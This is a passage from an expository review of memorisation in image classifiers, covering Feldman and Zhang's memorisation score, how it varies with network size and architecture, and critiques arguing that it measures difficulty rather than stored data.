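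Under Feldman and Zhang's threshold of 0.25, ResNet-110 memorises the willow tree but not the plain. ResNet-20 memorises both, though the willow tree is barely above the threshold and the plain is far above it. This is good evidence that size can change whether a network memorises some images.

### Why ambiguous images can go either way

Ambiguous images can have rising or falling trajectories. Lukasik and colleagues suggest that this is because the reasonable labels for such an image can differ in difficulty. Small networks tend to predict the label that is easier to learn, and larger networks shift towards the harder one. On this account, the memorisation score rises with model size if the dataset gives the image the easier label, and falls if it gives the harder one.

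The willow tree picture's memorisation score could rise or fall with model size, depending on which reasonable label the dataset's creators chose. An image's label does not affect runs that leave the image out, so the same predictions can be used to estimate the score if the label had been "forest". ResNet-20 predicts "forest" in 21% of these runs and ResNet-110 in 75%. Assuming both networks would also fit the new label, the score would fall from about 0.79 for ResNet-20 to 0.25 for ResNet-110.

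It is less certain that difficulty explains the shift. In the sunflower picture with the bee, ResNet-20 predicts "sunflower" 76% of the time and "bee" 18%, while ResNet-110 is almost evenly split between them. For another picture labelled "sunflower", ResNet-20 slightly favours "bee", and ResNet-110 predicts "sunflower" 75% of the time. For difficulty to explain both changes, "bee" would have to be the harder label for one picture and the easier label for the other, which is possible because a bee can be large in one photograph and tiny in another. But Lukasik and colleagues did not measure the difficulty of the labels separately, so their explanation could fit a change in either direction after the fact.

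### The concentric circles

For the more common case of hard images with correct labels, they built a small artificial example that shows what the network has learned. Each data point has two coordinates, so it can be plotted. The orange points form a ring. Most of the black points form a larger ring around it, but a handful, the outliers, lie inside the orange ring.

They removed one of the inner points and trained two kinds of network, several times each. The smaller has one hidden layer of 10,000 units and about 50,000 parameters, and the larger has four hidden layers of 500 units each and about 750,000 parameters. The smaller network learned separate black patches around the remaining inner points, and the removed point fell in the orange area between them. The larger network learned a single connected black region that also covered the removed point. It therefore classified the point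 correctly without training on it, so the point's memorisation score was lower. The score also fell when they widened networks of three and four layers.

The example shows how a larger network can avoid memorising a few unusual points by joining them into one region, whereas a smaller network fits each one as an exception. In terms of the long-tail theory, the larger network needs fewer examples of a rare subpopulation before it can recognise a new member.

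This depends on the removed point having neighbours of its own class. If it were the only black point inside the ring, the remaining points would provide no evidence that the centre is black, and a larger network would have no better basis for predicting it. The example therefore applies better to images with a few similar ones in the training set than to images that are the only ones of their kind. The two networks in the example also differ in depth, so it does not isolate the effect of size. A connected region in two dimensions is only an analogy for what a ResNet learns from photographs.

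### Do most images become less memorised?

The abstract of the 2023 preprint reports that "most samples experience decreased memorisation under larger models", and that the rest have cap-shaped or increasing trajectories. Lukasik and colleagues kept this claim, with a small change of tense, in the abstract of the version published in 2024. The preprint's own count of CIFAR-100 trajectories does not support it. The count depends on how large a change has to be before it registers, and they tried two thresholds:

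| Trajectory | Ignoring changes below 0.05 | Ignoring changes below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 24.3% | 39.5% |
| Increasing | 17.5% | 29.8% |
| Decreasing | 14.5% | 10.5% |
| Cap-shaped | 31.6% | 18.7% |
| Other | 12.1% | 1.6% |

Images with decreasing scores are the smallest of the four main groups at both thresholds. At the higher threshold, images with increasing scores outnumber them by nearly three to one. According to an appendix to the preprint, the scores mostly do not change much with depth, which fits the table better than the abstract does.

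A more generous count of decreasing images would include the cap-shaped ones, since their scores fall once the networks are large enough. This brings the total to 46.1% at the lower threshold and 29.2% at the higher one. Neither is a majority, and at the higher threshold the total is slightly below the share of increasing images.

The shares also change considerably between the two columns. Raising the threshold moves many images out of the cap-shaped group, and the increasing group grows by 12 points. For example, an image whose score rises by 0.4 and then falls by 0.07 is cap-shaped at a threshold of 0.05 but increasing at 0.10. Small drops at the end of a trajectory therefore have a large effect on the totals, and the estimates may not be precise enough to detect such drops.

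### Noise in the trajectories

With 400 runs, the typical error in a single score could be up to 0.11 by Feldman and Zhang's limit. A trajectory compares scores from different networks, and the typical error in the difference between two independent scores could be up to 0.16, which is larger than either threshold.

The limit is conservative, so a direct calculation is fairer. Take an image that every network fits and whose out-of-sample accuracy is exactly 0.5 at all seven sizes. About 120 runs leave it out at each size, so each estimate has a standard error of about 0.046. If the errors are independent across sizes, the highest and lowest of the seven estimates will differ by 0.12 on average. Noise alone would therefore often make the estimates vary by more than 0.10, even though the true trajectory is flat. For an image with an out-of-sample accuracy of 0.95, the average spread is about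 0.05, and it would still exceed the lower threshold about half the time.

Noise should also produce zigzags that fit none of the four types. This may be why the "other" group makes up 12.1% of the images at the lower threshold but only 1.6% at the higher one.

Noise cannot explain the large changes. For the plain and the willow tree, the change in the share of correct predictions is at least ten times its standard error, which is too large to arise by chance even for the most extreme of 50,000 images. Noise mainly affects images with middling scores and small changes, and it therefore affects the percentages in the table. Estimating every score from 4,000 runs, as Feldman and Zhang did for ResNet-50, would reduce the spread for the image with an accuracy of 0.5 to about 0.04, but would require 28,000 networks.

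### Do rising scores indicate bad labels?

Lukasik and colleagues suggest that one could look for bad labels among the images with rising scores, because many of the images they inspected looked ambiguous or mislabelled. But they inspected a small number of images, chosen mainly because their scores changed the most or the least, and they report no test in which people rated a random sample from each group without knowing how the scores had changed. The images with the largest increases can include many bad labels even if the thousands with milder increases do not.

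There is also reason to expect scores to rise on many images with good labels, because in-sample accuracy rises with depth. Lukasik and colleagues infer from this that out-of-sample accuracy must be falling for these images, but that follows only when the network already fits the image. If in-sample accuracy rises from 0.4 to 1 and out-of-sample accuracy from 0.1 to 0.3, the score rises from 0.3 to 0.7, although the larger network is three times as likely to predict the label without training on the image.

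One of the images they list as having a memorisation score that increases with model size is labelled "forest". When it is left out of training, both ResNet-20 and ResNet-110 classify it as "road" in every run. Its out-of-sample accuracy is therefore zero at both sizes, so any rise in its score could only come from the larger network fitting the label more often. A correctly labelled image that is the only one of its kind would behave the same way. Small networks would fail to fit it, large networks would memorise it, and no network would predict its label from the other images.

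This probably accounts for much of the increasing group. At the higher threshold, the group contains about 14,900 images, or 30% of the training set. Northcutt and colleagues found wrong labels on about 6% of ImageNet test images. If CIFAR-100 is similar, wrong labels can explain only a minority of the rising scores. Ambiguous images would add to this, but nobody has counted them. ResNet-8 gets about a third of its training images wrong, so many scores can rise as deeper networks begin to fit those images.

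A stricter test would use only images that the smaller network already fits, as Lukasik and colleagues did when they chose the willow tree. For these images, a rising score does mean that larger networks trained without the image are less likely to predict its given label. Even then, the label may be correct. Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues had earlier found something similar in images outside the training set, in *Deconstructing Distributions* (2022). They tracked predictions for individual images as a network's overall accuracy improved, mostly through longer training rather than larger size. In one ImageNet photograph labelled "Dalmatian", only the more accurate networks recognised a soccer ball, and they then stopped predicting "Dalmatian".

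This is the same kind of ambiguity as in the willow tree picture, but Kaplun and colleagues report that ambiguity and label noise explain only some of the images on which better networks do worse. They also collected 1,000 images from CINIC-10, a larger dataset with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10, to show how strong the effect can be. As networks improved by 20% on the CIFAR-10 test set, their accuracy on these images fell by nearly 20%. They describe the collection as having little label noise, so a drop in out-of-sample accuracy is a reason to check a label but not proof that it is wrong.

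### Later work on size

*What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* repeated part of the comparison on CIFAR-100 in 2025. It used 250 networks per setting, each trained on a random half of the data, which limits the typical error to about 0.13. As a ResNet-18 was made wider, the average score soon stopped rising, but the group of images with the highest scores kept growing. This agrees with Lukasik and colleagues, who also found that the group of images with scores near 1 grew.

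The paper's results on depth are harder to interpret. Scores fell considerably from ResNet-18 to ResNet-34 and ResNet-50. This resembles the smaller fall after ResNet-20, but the researchers warn that the two deeper networks overfitted. In a network that fits its training set, overfitting lowers test accuracy, so it should raise the average score. Something else about how these networks trained may have affected the result, but the paper does not investigate it.

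In the same paper, the researchers also changed the scores without changing the size of the network. They trained ResNet-18 on the first 10, 20, 50 or all 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and compared the scores of the images in the first ten classes. These scores rose with the number of classes, although the images and their labels stayed the same. The researchers suggest that a network with limited capacity has to learn more general features when there are more classes, and that these features miss the details of unusual images. A simpler explanation is that each added class gives the network another label to confuse with the right one. An unusual maple tree is easier to label when the dataset has no oaks or willows. Under either explanation, whether a network has to memorise an image depends on how hard the whole task is for a network of that size.

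## The view that the memorisation score measures difficulty, not memory

When a network fits every training image correctly, an image's memorisation score is one minus its out-of-sample accuracy, so scores differ between images only because of the runs that left them out. Becker and colleagues therefore argue that the score measures generalisation rather than memory, and they compare leaving out an image to using a validation set of one image. On this view, a high score shows that an image is hard to classify from the rest of the dataset, or that few others resemble it, but not how much the network has stored about it.

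Feldman and Zhang accept that an image's memorisation score is typically one minus its out-of-sample accuracy, which Jiang and colleagues had independently used to measure how regular an image is. They argue that this is because a network has to memorise a hard-to-predict label in order to fit it. The dispute is over whether the score is the right test of memory, and whether a network can also store images with low scores.

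### Near-identical images

Like the two copies of the odd photograph, Becker and colleagues' main example is a pair of very similar images from one class that look like nothing else in the dataset. A network may memorise both, but neither gets a high score.

Suppose that a network labels both images correctly whenever at least one of them is in the training set, and only 10% of the time when both are missing. With random 70% subsets, about 70% of the runs that lack the first image still include the second. The first image's out-of-sample accuracy is then 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.73, and its score is 0.27. Without the second image, its score would be 0.90. Each further copy lowers the score again:

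| Near-identical images in the dataset | Out-of-sample accuracy | Memorisation score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

A lower score does not necessarily mean that the network has stored less. In the language-model experiment by Meeus and colleagues, near-duplicates lowered self-influence. But the model's answers matched the training answers more closely for texts with near-duplicates than for unique texts, scoring 0.36 against 0.07 on BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences.

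Researchers can correct for this without redefining memorisation. Of 4,000 runs on 70% subsets, about 360 will lack both images of a pair. Comparing those runs with runs that include both gives 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, the score that a single image would have had. This requires knowing which images form pairs, but influence scores can help find them. In the example, the second image's influence on the first is also 0.27, the same as the first image's influence on itself. Meeus and colleagues use the ratio of the strongest influence on an example to the second strongest. In their language model, this ratio averaged 9.1 for unique texts and 1.3 for texts with near-duplicates.

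The objection is therefore right that scores for single images have a weakness, but it does not show that comparing training runs with and without some of the data is the wrong way to measure memorisation.

### What pure memorisation looks like

To study memory separately from difficulty, researchers need a task on which generalisation is impossible. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, created one by replacing the labels of CIFAR-10 with random ones. With the training settings unchanged, a small version of the Inception network fitted 100% of the random labels. Its test accuracy was 9.8%, about the same as guessing among ten classes. With the true labels, it also reached 100% training accuracy, but its test accuracy was 85.8%. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of more than a million random labels. Networks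 could also fit the CIFAR-10 labels when the images were replaced with random noise.

Feldman's score behaves sensibly in this extreme case. Its average equals the gap between training and test accuracy, so it would be about 0.90 for the Inception network trained on random labels and 0.14 with the true ones.

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, tested whether networks learn real images in the same way as noise. They trained a small network 100 times from random starts, for one pass through the data each time, and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, it got many examples right almost every time and others wrong almost every time. With random pixels, the error rates of the examples differed no more than chance would predict. Real images with random labels fell in between, which suggests that the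 network still used some patterns the images shared. Arpit and colleagues conclude that networks do not simply memorise real data, and that they learn simple patterns first.

Attri and Guth examined what such networks do with new images. They trained 20 networks from different random starts on CIFAR-10 with the true labels, 20 with one fixed set of random labels, and 20 with random pixels. The networks with random labels eventually agreed almost perfectly on the training images. But on test images, they grew more confident and disagreed more as training went on. Across many random starts, a test image was about equally likely to get any label. This counts against the idea that a memorising network works like a lookup table that returns the label of the most similar training image. If all the networks used the same measure of similarity, they would return the same label for a new image.

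These results also suggest that under pure memorisation, every image would have a memorisation score close to 0.9. If the predictions for an image left out of training are spread evenly over ten labels, its out-of-sample accuracy is about 0.1, whichever image it is. On real datasets, the scores cluster near both 0 and 1 because some images are easy to predict from the others and some are not. Becker and colleagues are right that difficulty shapes the distribution.

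### How often a network must train on each image

If a network stored every random label separately, the number of times it had to train on an image would not depend on how many other images there were. If the labels competed for space, this number would rise with the size of the dataset. Attri and Guth found that it fell. They trained networks on between 3,125 and 50,000 images and counted the passes needed to reach 95% training accuracy. A simple formula fits the results:

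passes = a + b/n

Here n is the number of images. The constant a was about 35 for random labels, 29 for random pixels and 10 for true labels, while b was between 72,000 and 78,000 in all three cases. With random labels, each image therefore had to be shown about 59 times in the smallest dataset and 36 times in the largest.

Attri and Guth conclude that networks do not memorise arbitrary labels independently of one another, but they do not identify the mechanism. A simple explanation that fits the formula is that training may need a fixed number of updates to get started, which a larger dataset spreads over more images. Making b/n passes through n images takes b presentations, or about 700 updates at their batch size of 108, whatever the size of the dataset. The similar values of b for three very different tasks also fit this explanation.

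The trend may not be general. Attri and Guth ran each setting only once, and with random pixels the advantage of larger datasets disappeared when they increased the batch size along with the dataset. Arpit and colleagues had found the opposite, that larger noisy datasets took more passes to fit. They trained a fully connected network to 100% training accuracy, so it may have been closer to the limit of what it could store.

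### The random-label head

Training a whole network on random labels shows how much it can store, but not how much it stores during ordinary training. Becker and colleagues try to measure this with a random-label head, the small extra layer from their penalty experiments, which predicts each image's additional random label from the network's final features. For measurement, the head's errors change only its own weights, so the rest of the network trains on the true labels as usual. They use 10,000 possible random labels for CIFAR-100 and 100,000 for ImageNet, and measure the share of training images whose random label the head predicts correctly.

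An image's random label is unrelated to its class, so how well the network generalises to the image should not directly affect the result.

The idea comes from Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a family of functions can fit random labels. For m examples and two possible labels, it is

R = E[max over h of (1/m) Σ σᵢh(xᵢ)]

where σᵢ is a random label of +1 or −1 for example xᵢ, h is a function in the family, and E is the average over random labellings. R is 1 if some function in the family fits every labelling perfectly, and close to 0 if none does much better than chance. In a standard theorem, the test error is at most the training error plus R plus a small term. Zhang and colleagues noted that R is about 1 for networks that fit random labels, which makes this limit useless. The random-label head gives a rough estimate of the same kind for the features that one network has actually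 learned.

In a ViT-B/32 vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the head recovered about 70% of the random labels. Guessing would recover one in 100,000. Recovery began to rise slightly before the training and test accuracies moved apart, at around the 20th pass. Becker and colleagues also trained a head on the features of a frozen network with its random starting weights. That head failed to fit the random labels, so the head cannot memorise ImageNet by itself from arbitrary features.

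In another test, they trained the transformer on a dataset with some wrong labels and applied standard methods against overfitting, such as dropout, which switches off random units during training. When they applied these methods more strongly, the network fitted fewer of the wrong labels and the head recovered fewer of the random labels. This is good evidence that the head's average accuracy follows the overall amount of memorisation.

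The 70% figure also depends on the size of the head, so it does not mean that the transformer memorised 70% of ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, a head with 1,024 random labels recovered them only when the dataset was small, though a larger head could recover all of them on the full dataset. Adding a hidden layer to the head also increased recovery.

It is also unclear how much of the result depends on the network having trained on these particular images. A well-trained network may produce distinctive features for any photograph, even one it was not trained on. One could check this by training a head on random labels for new photographs and comparing how many labels it recovers for them and for the training images.

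Like Feldman's score, the head may understate what the network has stored about a pair of near-identical images. The two images should have nearly identical features but usually have different random labels, so a simple head would struggle to tell them apart.

### Two scores for the same images

Becker and colleagues used a WideResNet to compute Feldman's score and random-label accuracy for every CIFAR-100 training image. They averaged each image's random-label accuracy over 50 training runs. These averages roughly follow a bell curve, whereas Feldman's scores cluster near both ends of their range. The two measures were almost uncorrelated, with a coefficient of 0.08.

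Noise in the random-label measure cannot explain this. When Becker and colleagues repeated the measurement with independent runs, the two sets of results correlated at about 0.9. The head therefore measures a stable property of each image, but a different one from the property Feldman's score measures.

They take the low correlation to support their view that less memorisation and better generalisation do not necessarily go together. But the correlation does not show which measure is better called memorisation. The head never receives the class labels, so it cannot show whether the network labels a frog "cat" only because it trained on that frog. It can show that the frog's features are distinctive, but that may be just as true of a correctly labelled frog.

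### MachineMem

An older measure of memory also works without class labels. In *What Images are More Memorable to Machines?*, Han, Zhan and colleagues (2022) adapted a game in which people watch a long series of images and report any repeats. They first trained a ResNet-50 on 1,000 images to recognise how far each had been rotated. The network then learned to distinguish 500 of those images from 500 new ones. Finally, it classified the other 500 original images as seen or unseen. Han and colleagues repeated this 100 times, keeping the final 500 images and replacing the rest. An image's MachineMem score is the share of runs in which the network classified it as seen.

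Han and colleagues scored 58,741 photographs, and the average was 0.68. Dark images and images with strong contrast tended to score higher, with absolute rank correlations of 0.40 and 0.33. Images with several objects also scored higher, but that correlation was only 0.09. When they used an image generator to alter pictures so that their predicted scores rose, the pictures often became more complex. The scores were almost unrelated to how well people remember the same images.

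MachineMem has no equivalent of the second term in Feldman's definition. The network has already trained on every image it scores, and Han and colleagues do not subtract how often it would classify the same image as seen if it had not trained on it. A dark, high-contrast photograph might get a high score because the network tends to classify all such photographs as seen. Han and colleagues checked how reliable the network's predictions were on separate seen and unseen images, and the resulting scores were similar to the originals. But this checks the predictions as a whole and does not correct each image's score. The higher scores of dark and complex images may therefore be partly due to a bias in the test.

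### Where the network stores the labels

Feldman and Zhang tried to save computing time by retraining only the last layer of ResNet-50, and found just 38 images with scores above 0.25. This result also gives some evidence about where a network stores memorised labels. The last layer had more than 200,000 weights, which was enough to memorise labels, and the networks' test accuracy was 75.8%, almost the same as that of the network that had supplied the frozen layers.

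Feldman and Zhang infer that most of the memorisation happens before the last layer. By the time a memorised image reaches that layer, its features are already close to those of other images with the same label. A frog labelled "cat" would have features like a cat's, so even a last layer never trained on the frog would predict "cat".

The experiment also shows how a network can store a label without the score detecting it. The frozen layers still held the memorised labels, but a score measures only memorisation in the part of training the researchers repeat.

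Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, found similar results with wrong labels. They trained a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images mislabelled. They then reset one layer to its starting weights and retrained only that layer, using only the correctly labelled images. For most layers, including the last few, the network still predicted nearly all of the wrong labels. In further tests, switching off about five neurons or channels, scattered over several layers, was often enough to change the prediction for an image.

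Memory that is spread over many layers is compatible with another result from Becker and colleagues, although the two may seem to conflict. When they attached a separate head after each of the transformer's twelve blocks, recovery was close to zero after the first block and much higher after the later ones. The head measures where a single layer can easily tell images apart, which need not be where the network stores anything. The output of the first block still contains a great deal of detail about each picture, but not in a form that the head can use.

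### Label memorisation and stored data

Feldman describes a label as memorised if the network fits it well "despite being hard to predict based on the rest of the dataset". A high score requires both conditions, so a frog labelled "cat" that a small network fails to fit scores near 0, although a pure measure of difficulty would rank it among the hardest images. In a network that fits every training label, only difficulty separates the images' scores. But if the network predicts a label that it could not have learned from the other images, it must have learned that label from the image itself, so the difficulty is evidence of memorisation.

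Maini and colleagues provide some experimental support for this. They changed the training procedure so that a small group of neurons was active only for particular images, which concentrated memorisation in those neurons. Switching them off reduced the network's accuracy on mislabelled CIFAR-10 images from 99% to 3%, but had only a minor effect on correctly labelled ones. The correctly labelled images that the network then got wrong were atypical or ambiguous, and such images tend to have high memorisation scores.

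The near-identical images fit Feldman's definition too. The network's label for either image does not depend on that image alone, so a low score is correct. Feldman's definition was not meant to measure how much the network has stored about the pair.

Brown, Bun, Feldman and colleagues (2020) made this distinction explicit in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* They contrast label memorisation with storing the training examples themselves. They measure this storage by how many bits of information the finished model contains about its training data, excluding information about the general patterns that the data came from.

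In one of Brown and colleagues' artificial tasks, each example is a list of yes-or-no features. Each class fixes the values of a few features, and the rest are random. An algorithm with only one example of a class cannot tell which features are fixed, so it has to store most of them to recognise the next example. Brown and colleagues prove that, on tasks of this kind, any algorithm with nearly the best possible accuracy must store an amount of information proportional to the size of the whole training set, most of it irrelevant to the task.

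Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, add that label memorisation "does not, in general, require memorization of data points". They also show that learning requires storing less data as the number of examples grows. In one of their models, the minimum amount of irrelevant information stored falls in proportion to the number of examples of a class.

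In these theories, both kinds of memorisation are greatest for examples that have few others like them. A good measure of stored data should therefore agree at least partly with Feldman's score on a dataset like CIFAR-100, where many images are rare, but the random-label head hardly agrees with the score. Either real photographs differ from the artificial tasks in some important way, or the head mostly measures how distinctive an image's features are rather than how much the network has stored about the image.

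## Whether different architectures memorise the same images

A memorisation score comes from one training procedure, usually with one architecture. If every architecture memorised the same images, memorisation would mainly reflect the dataset, and a list of memorised images made with ResNet-50 would also hold for a vision transformer. If the lists differed, memorisation would depend on the network as well as the images. The plain and the willow tree show that a single image can become memorised, or stop being memorised, as a ResNet gets deeper. It is less clear how much of the list changes with the architecture.

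### Similar distributions and shared images

Two networks that each memorise four images out of ten can have identical histograms of memorisation scores, with four images near 1 and six near 0, whether they memorise the same four images or completely different ones. Telling these cases apart requires comparing the two networks' scores for each image.

The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of images on both lists by the number on at least one:

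J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If the first network memorises images 1 to 4 and the second memorises images 3 to 6, they have two images in common out of six distinct images, so J = 2/6 = 0.33. J ranges from 0, when the networks have no memorised images in common, to 1, when they memorise exactly the same images.

Unrelated lists also overlap by chance. *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (Daga and Ramu, 2026) gives their expected Jaccard similarity as k/(2 − k) when each list contains a share k of the images. For k = 0.4 this is 0.25, so the 0.33 in the example is little evidence of agreement. ResNet-50 memorises 36% of CIFAR-100 at the threshold of 0.25, so an unrelated list of the same length would have a Jaccard similarity of about 0.22 with ResNet-50's list.

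### Four convolutional networks

The most direct comparison is by Feldman and Zhang (2020), who computed memorisation scores on CIFAR-100 for ResNet-50, ResNet-18, Inception and DenseNet-100, a network in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block. Each set of scores came from 2,000 training runs. They compared every architecture with ResNet-50 at a range of thresholds, using the Jaccard similarity and the average difference between an image's two scores. They also compared ResNet-50 with a second, independent set of 2,000 ResNet-50 runs to see how much disagreement chance alone produces.

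The two sets of ResNet-50 scores were almost the same. The other architectures also memorised largely the same images as ResNet-50, and the differences in scores closely followed the differences in accuracy. Feldman and Zhang conclude that the scores may not depend much on architecture if the networks are about equally accurate.

The link with accuracy comes partly from using a fixed threshold. A less accurate network that still fits every training label has a higher average score, so more of its images pass any given threshold. If ResNet-50 memorises 18,000 images and a weaker network memorises the same 18,000 plus 4,000 others, their Jaccard similarity is 0.82, even if both rank the images in the same order. Comparing lists of equal length, such as each network's top 10%, would remove this effect.

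Even with a Jaccard similarity as high as 0.8, two networks that each memorise 18,000 images share 16,000 of them, and each memorises 2,000 that the other does not. The experiment therefore does not conflict with the finding that memorisation of some images changes considerably with network size. It also covers only convolutional networks, which all slide small filters across the image. Architectures that process images differently would be a harder test of whether networks memorise the same images.

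### Vision transformers

In *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers*, Zhao, Luca and Triantafillou (2026) computed Feldman's scores for two transformers. They mainly studied unlearning, which means removing the influence of chosen training images from a trained network. Some unlearning methods treat highly memorised images differently from others, so the researchers first checked whether transformers memorise in the same way as convolutional networks.

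ViT-Small relates every patch of an image to every other patch. Swin-Tiny relates patches within small windows and merges them in later layers, which makes it more like a convolutional network. On CIFAR-100, both had memorisation score distributions close to the one Feldman and Zhang published for ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10, the average score was 0.09 for ViT-Small and 0.17 for Swin-Tiny, both somewhat lower than for ResNet-18. Zhao and colleagues conclude that transformers and convolutional networks have fundamentally similar memorisation patterns.

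The histograms don't fully support that conclusion. Zhao and colleagues do not report how many images score high in both a transformer and a ResNet. Each memorises about a third of the images, and the histograms would look the same whether those were the same images or entirely different ones.

Pretraining also complicates the comparison. The transformers had learned to classify ImageNet before they trained on CIFAR, while Feldman and Zhang trained their ResNet-50 from scratch. A transformer trained on CIFAR without a particular frog image has still learned about frogs from ImageNet, so its accuracy on that image is likely to be higher and the image's memorisation score lower.

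The unlearning experiments suggest that this effect is large on CIFAR-10. Zhao and colleagues removed 3,000 training images, 1,000 each with low, medium and high values on a quick-to-compute proxy for the memorisation score, and retrained the networks without them. ResNet-18 then labelled 50% of the removed images correctly, Swin-Tiny 92% and ViT-Small 94%. ViT-Small got only about 180 of the 3,000 wrong, so even if all of those errors were among the 1,000 images with high proxy values, it labelled more than 800 of that group correctly without training on them. The gap was much smaller on CIFAR-100, where ResNet-50 labelled 64% correctly and both transformers about 70%.

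Swin-Tiny's average score on CIFAR-10 was nearly twice ViT-Small's. Pretraining cannot easily explain this difference, since both were pretrained on ImageNet. The way each network relates patches may contribute, though the two also differ in size. Training the transformers from scratch, or pretraining the ResNets, would help separate the effects of architecture and pretraining.

### Classes and dataset size

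The contrast between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 suggests that the dataset can matter more than the architecture. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* examined this with more than 3,500 trained networks. Memorisation scores for the first ten classes of CIFAR-100 rose as the training set included more classes. The researchers found the same trend for the first 20 and the first 50 classes, and on Tiny ImageNet.

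Fewer classes also meant fewer training images, so the researchers tested dataset size separately by training on between 10% and 90% of CIFAR-10. Scores mostly rose as the dataset shrank, although the average dropped at the smallest size. In the experiment with classes, the smaller datasets had lower scores, so the number of classes must have had a larger effect than the number of images. The researchers also compared two datasets of 25,000 images. The average score was above 0.4 with 50 classes from CIFAR-100 and below 0.2 with half of CIFAR-10.

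This last comparison also changes the number of images per class, which is 2,500 in half of CIFAR-10 and 500 in the CIFAR-100 subset. The experiment that adds classes avoids this problem by keeping 500 images in every class. So even if all architectures memorised the same images, which images they memorised would still depend on the other classes in the dataset.

The order of training also matters. In the same paper, a network learned CIFAR-100 ten classes at a time and could revisit only 500 stored images from earlier classes. After two further groups of classes, its accuracy on images with scores above 0.25 fell sharply. Accuracy stayed high when the network could revisit all the earlier images. The researchers warn that scores from ordinary training may not identify the images a network memorises when it learns the classes in stages.

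### Images that every network gets right or wrong

The memorisation scores of a network that interpolates depend only on its out-of-sample accuracy, so studies of new images can show whether to expect different architectures to memorise the same images. *Trivial or impossible* (Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, 2021) compared the predictions of 13 networks on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, which none of the networks had trained on. Most were versions of ResNet-18 with a different optimiser, learning rate, data order or random initialisation, and some had a different architecture.

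All 13 networks labelled the same 48.2% of the images correctly and the same 14.3% incorrectly, so any differences in their accuracy could come only from the remaining 37.5%. Their average accuracy was 69%. If every image were equally hard and the networks made independent errors, they would all be right on about 0.8% of the images and all wrong on practically none.

Meding and colleagues also measured the agreement between pairs of networks with Cohen's kappa:

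κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two networks agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong. If each is 69% accurate, they would agree on about 57% of images by chance. Kappa was around 0.7, which corresponds to agreement on about 87% of images. The two networks' lists of misclassified images would then have a Jaccard similarity of about 0.66, compared with 0.18 for unrelated lists.

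Replacing ResNet-18 with the convolutional network DenseNet-121 lowered kappa only slightly more than allowing small random variations in the graphics processor's arithmetic did. Much of the disagreement between these architectures may therefore come from differences that also arise between training runs of the same architecture.

Meding and colleagues repeated the count with 11 very different models, including a vision transformer, a heavily compressed network and CLIP, which learns from images paired with text. At least 10 of the 11 models were right on 46.0% of the images, and at least 10 were wrong on 11.5%. Wrong labels explained only a small part of the images that every model missed. People who rated a sample of the images more often found several kinds of object or an unusual presentation in the harder ones. The models' average accuracy was 61% on images with a normal presentation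 and 34% on those with a very odd presentation.

If the first set of percentages also held for training images, and if all 13 networks fitted their training sets, every network would have to memorise the 14.3% whose labels none of them could predict, and none would need to memorise the 48.2%. Whether the remaining images were memorised would depend on the network, or just on the training run. These figures are rough because many ImageNet networks do not fit their training sets completely, but they suggest that there is a large group of images that all the networks memorise and a group of similar size or larger that only some memorise.

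The networks do differ on the images in that middle group. When Meding and colleagues removed the images that every network got right or every network got wrong, kappa dropped to nearly zero for many pairs. Some drop was inevitable, because the networks agreed on every image removed. But more agreement should have remained if the networks had also shared a clear order of difficulty among the other images.

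### Agreement between runs of one architecture

Researchers can attribute a difference to the architecture only if they know how much two runs of the same architecture differ. Feldman and Zhang's two sets of ResNet-50 scores were nearly identical because each was an average over 2,000 runs. Results from single networks vary much more from run to run.

*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) examines LiRA, a privacy attack of the kind that Carlini and colleagues ran on CIFAR-10. With the attack set to make almost no false positives, the images it identified as most exposed differed greatly between runs with identical training settings. There was little agreement even on the nine images with the most support across runs. Small changes easily move an image on or off the list at such an extreme threshold, but the result still shows that a stable average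 score does not mean that every trained network has the same most exposed images.

Averaging over a few runs only partly removes the variation between runs. Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, trained 40 ResNet-20 models on CIFAR-10 and calculated several measures of example difficulty, such as an image's average loss during training. When they compared rankings based on two separate sets of five runs, the median image moved by 1,500 to 5,000 places, or 3% to 10% of the dataset, depending on the measure. Hard images generally varied more between runs than easy ones.

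Daga and Ramu compared runs within and between architectures on the same images. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 and a DeiT-Small (a vision transformer), both pretrained on ImageNet, on a dataset of 2,064 retinal scans in seven classes and another of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. After each pass, they recorded which training images the network labelled correctly. An image counts as forgotten when the network labels it correctly after one pass and wrongly after the next.

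They ran each architecture ten times on the same training images, summarised each image's record with a decay rate, and correlated the rates between runs. The last column of the table estimates what the correlation between architectures would be without run-to-run noise. It is the correlation between two architectures divided by the geometric mean of the correlations within each. This is a standard correction, but it assumes independent noise and is only approximate for ranks.

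| Dataset | Two ResNet-18 runs | Two DeiT-Small runs | ResNet-18 and DeiT-Small | Corrected for noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal scans | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| Birds | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.48 |

Two runs of the same architecture produce only moderately correlated rankings of how easily images are forgotten, and the correlation between two different architectures is lower. Noise in the rankings explains much of the low correlation between architectures, but the correlation stays well below 1 even after correcting for this noise. The two architectures seem to share only part of their ranking.

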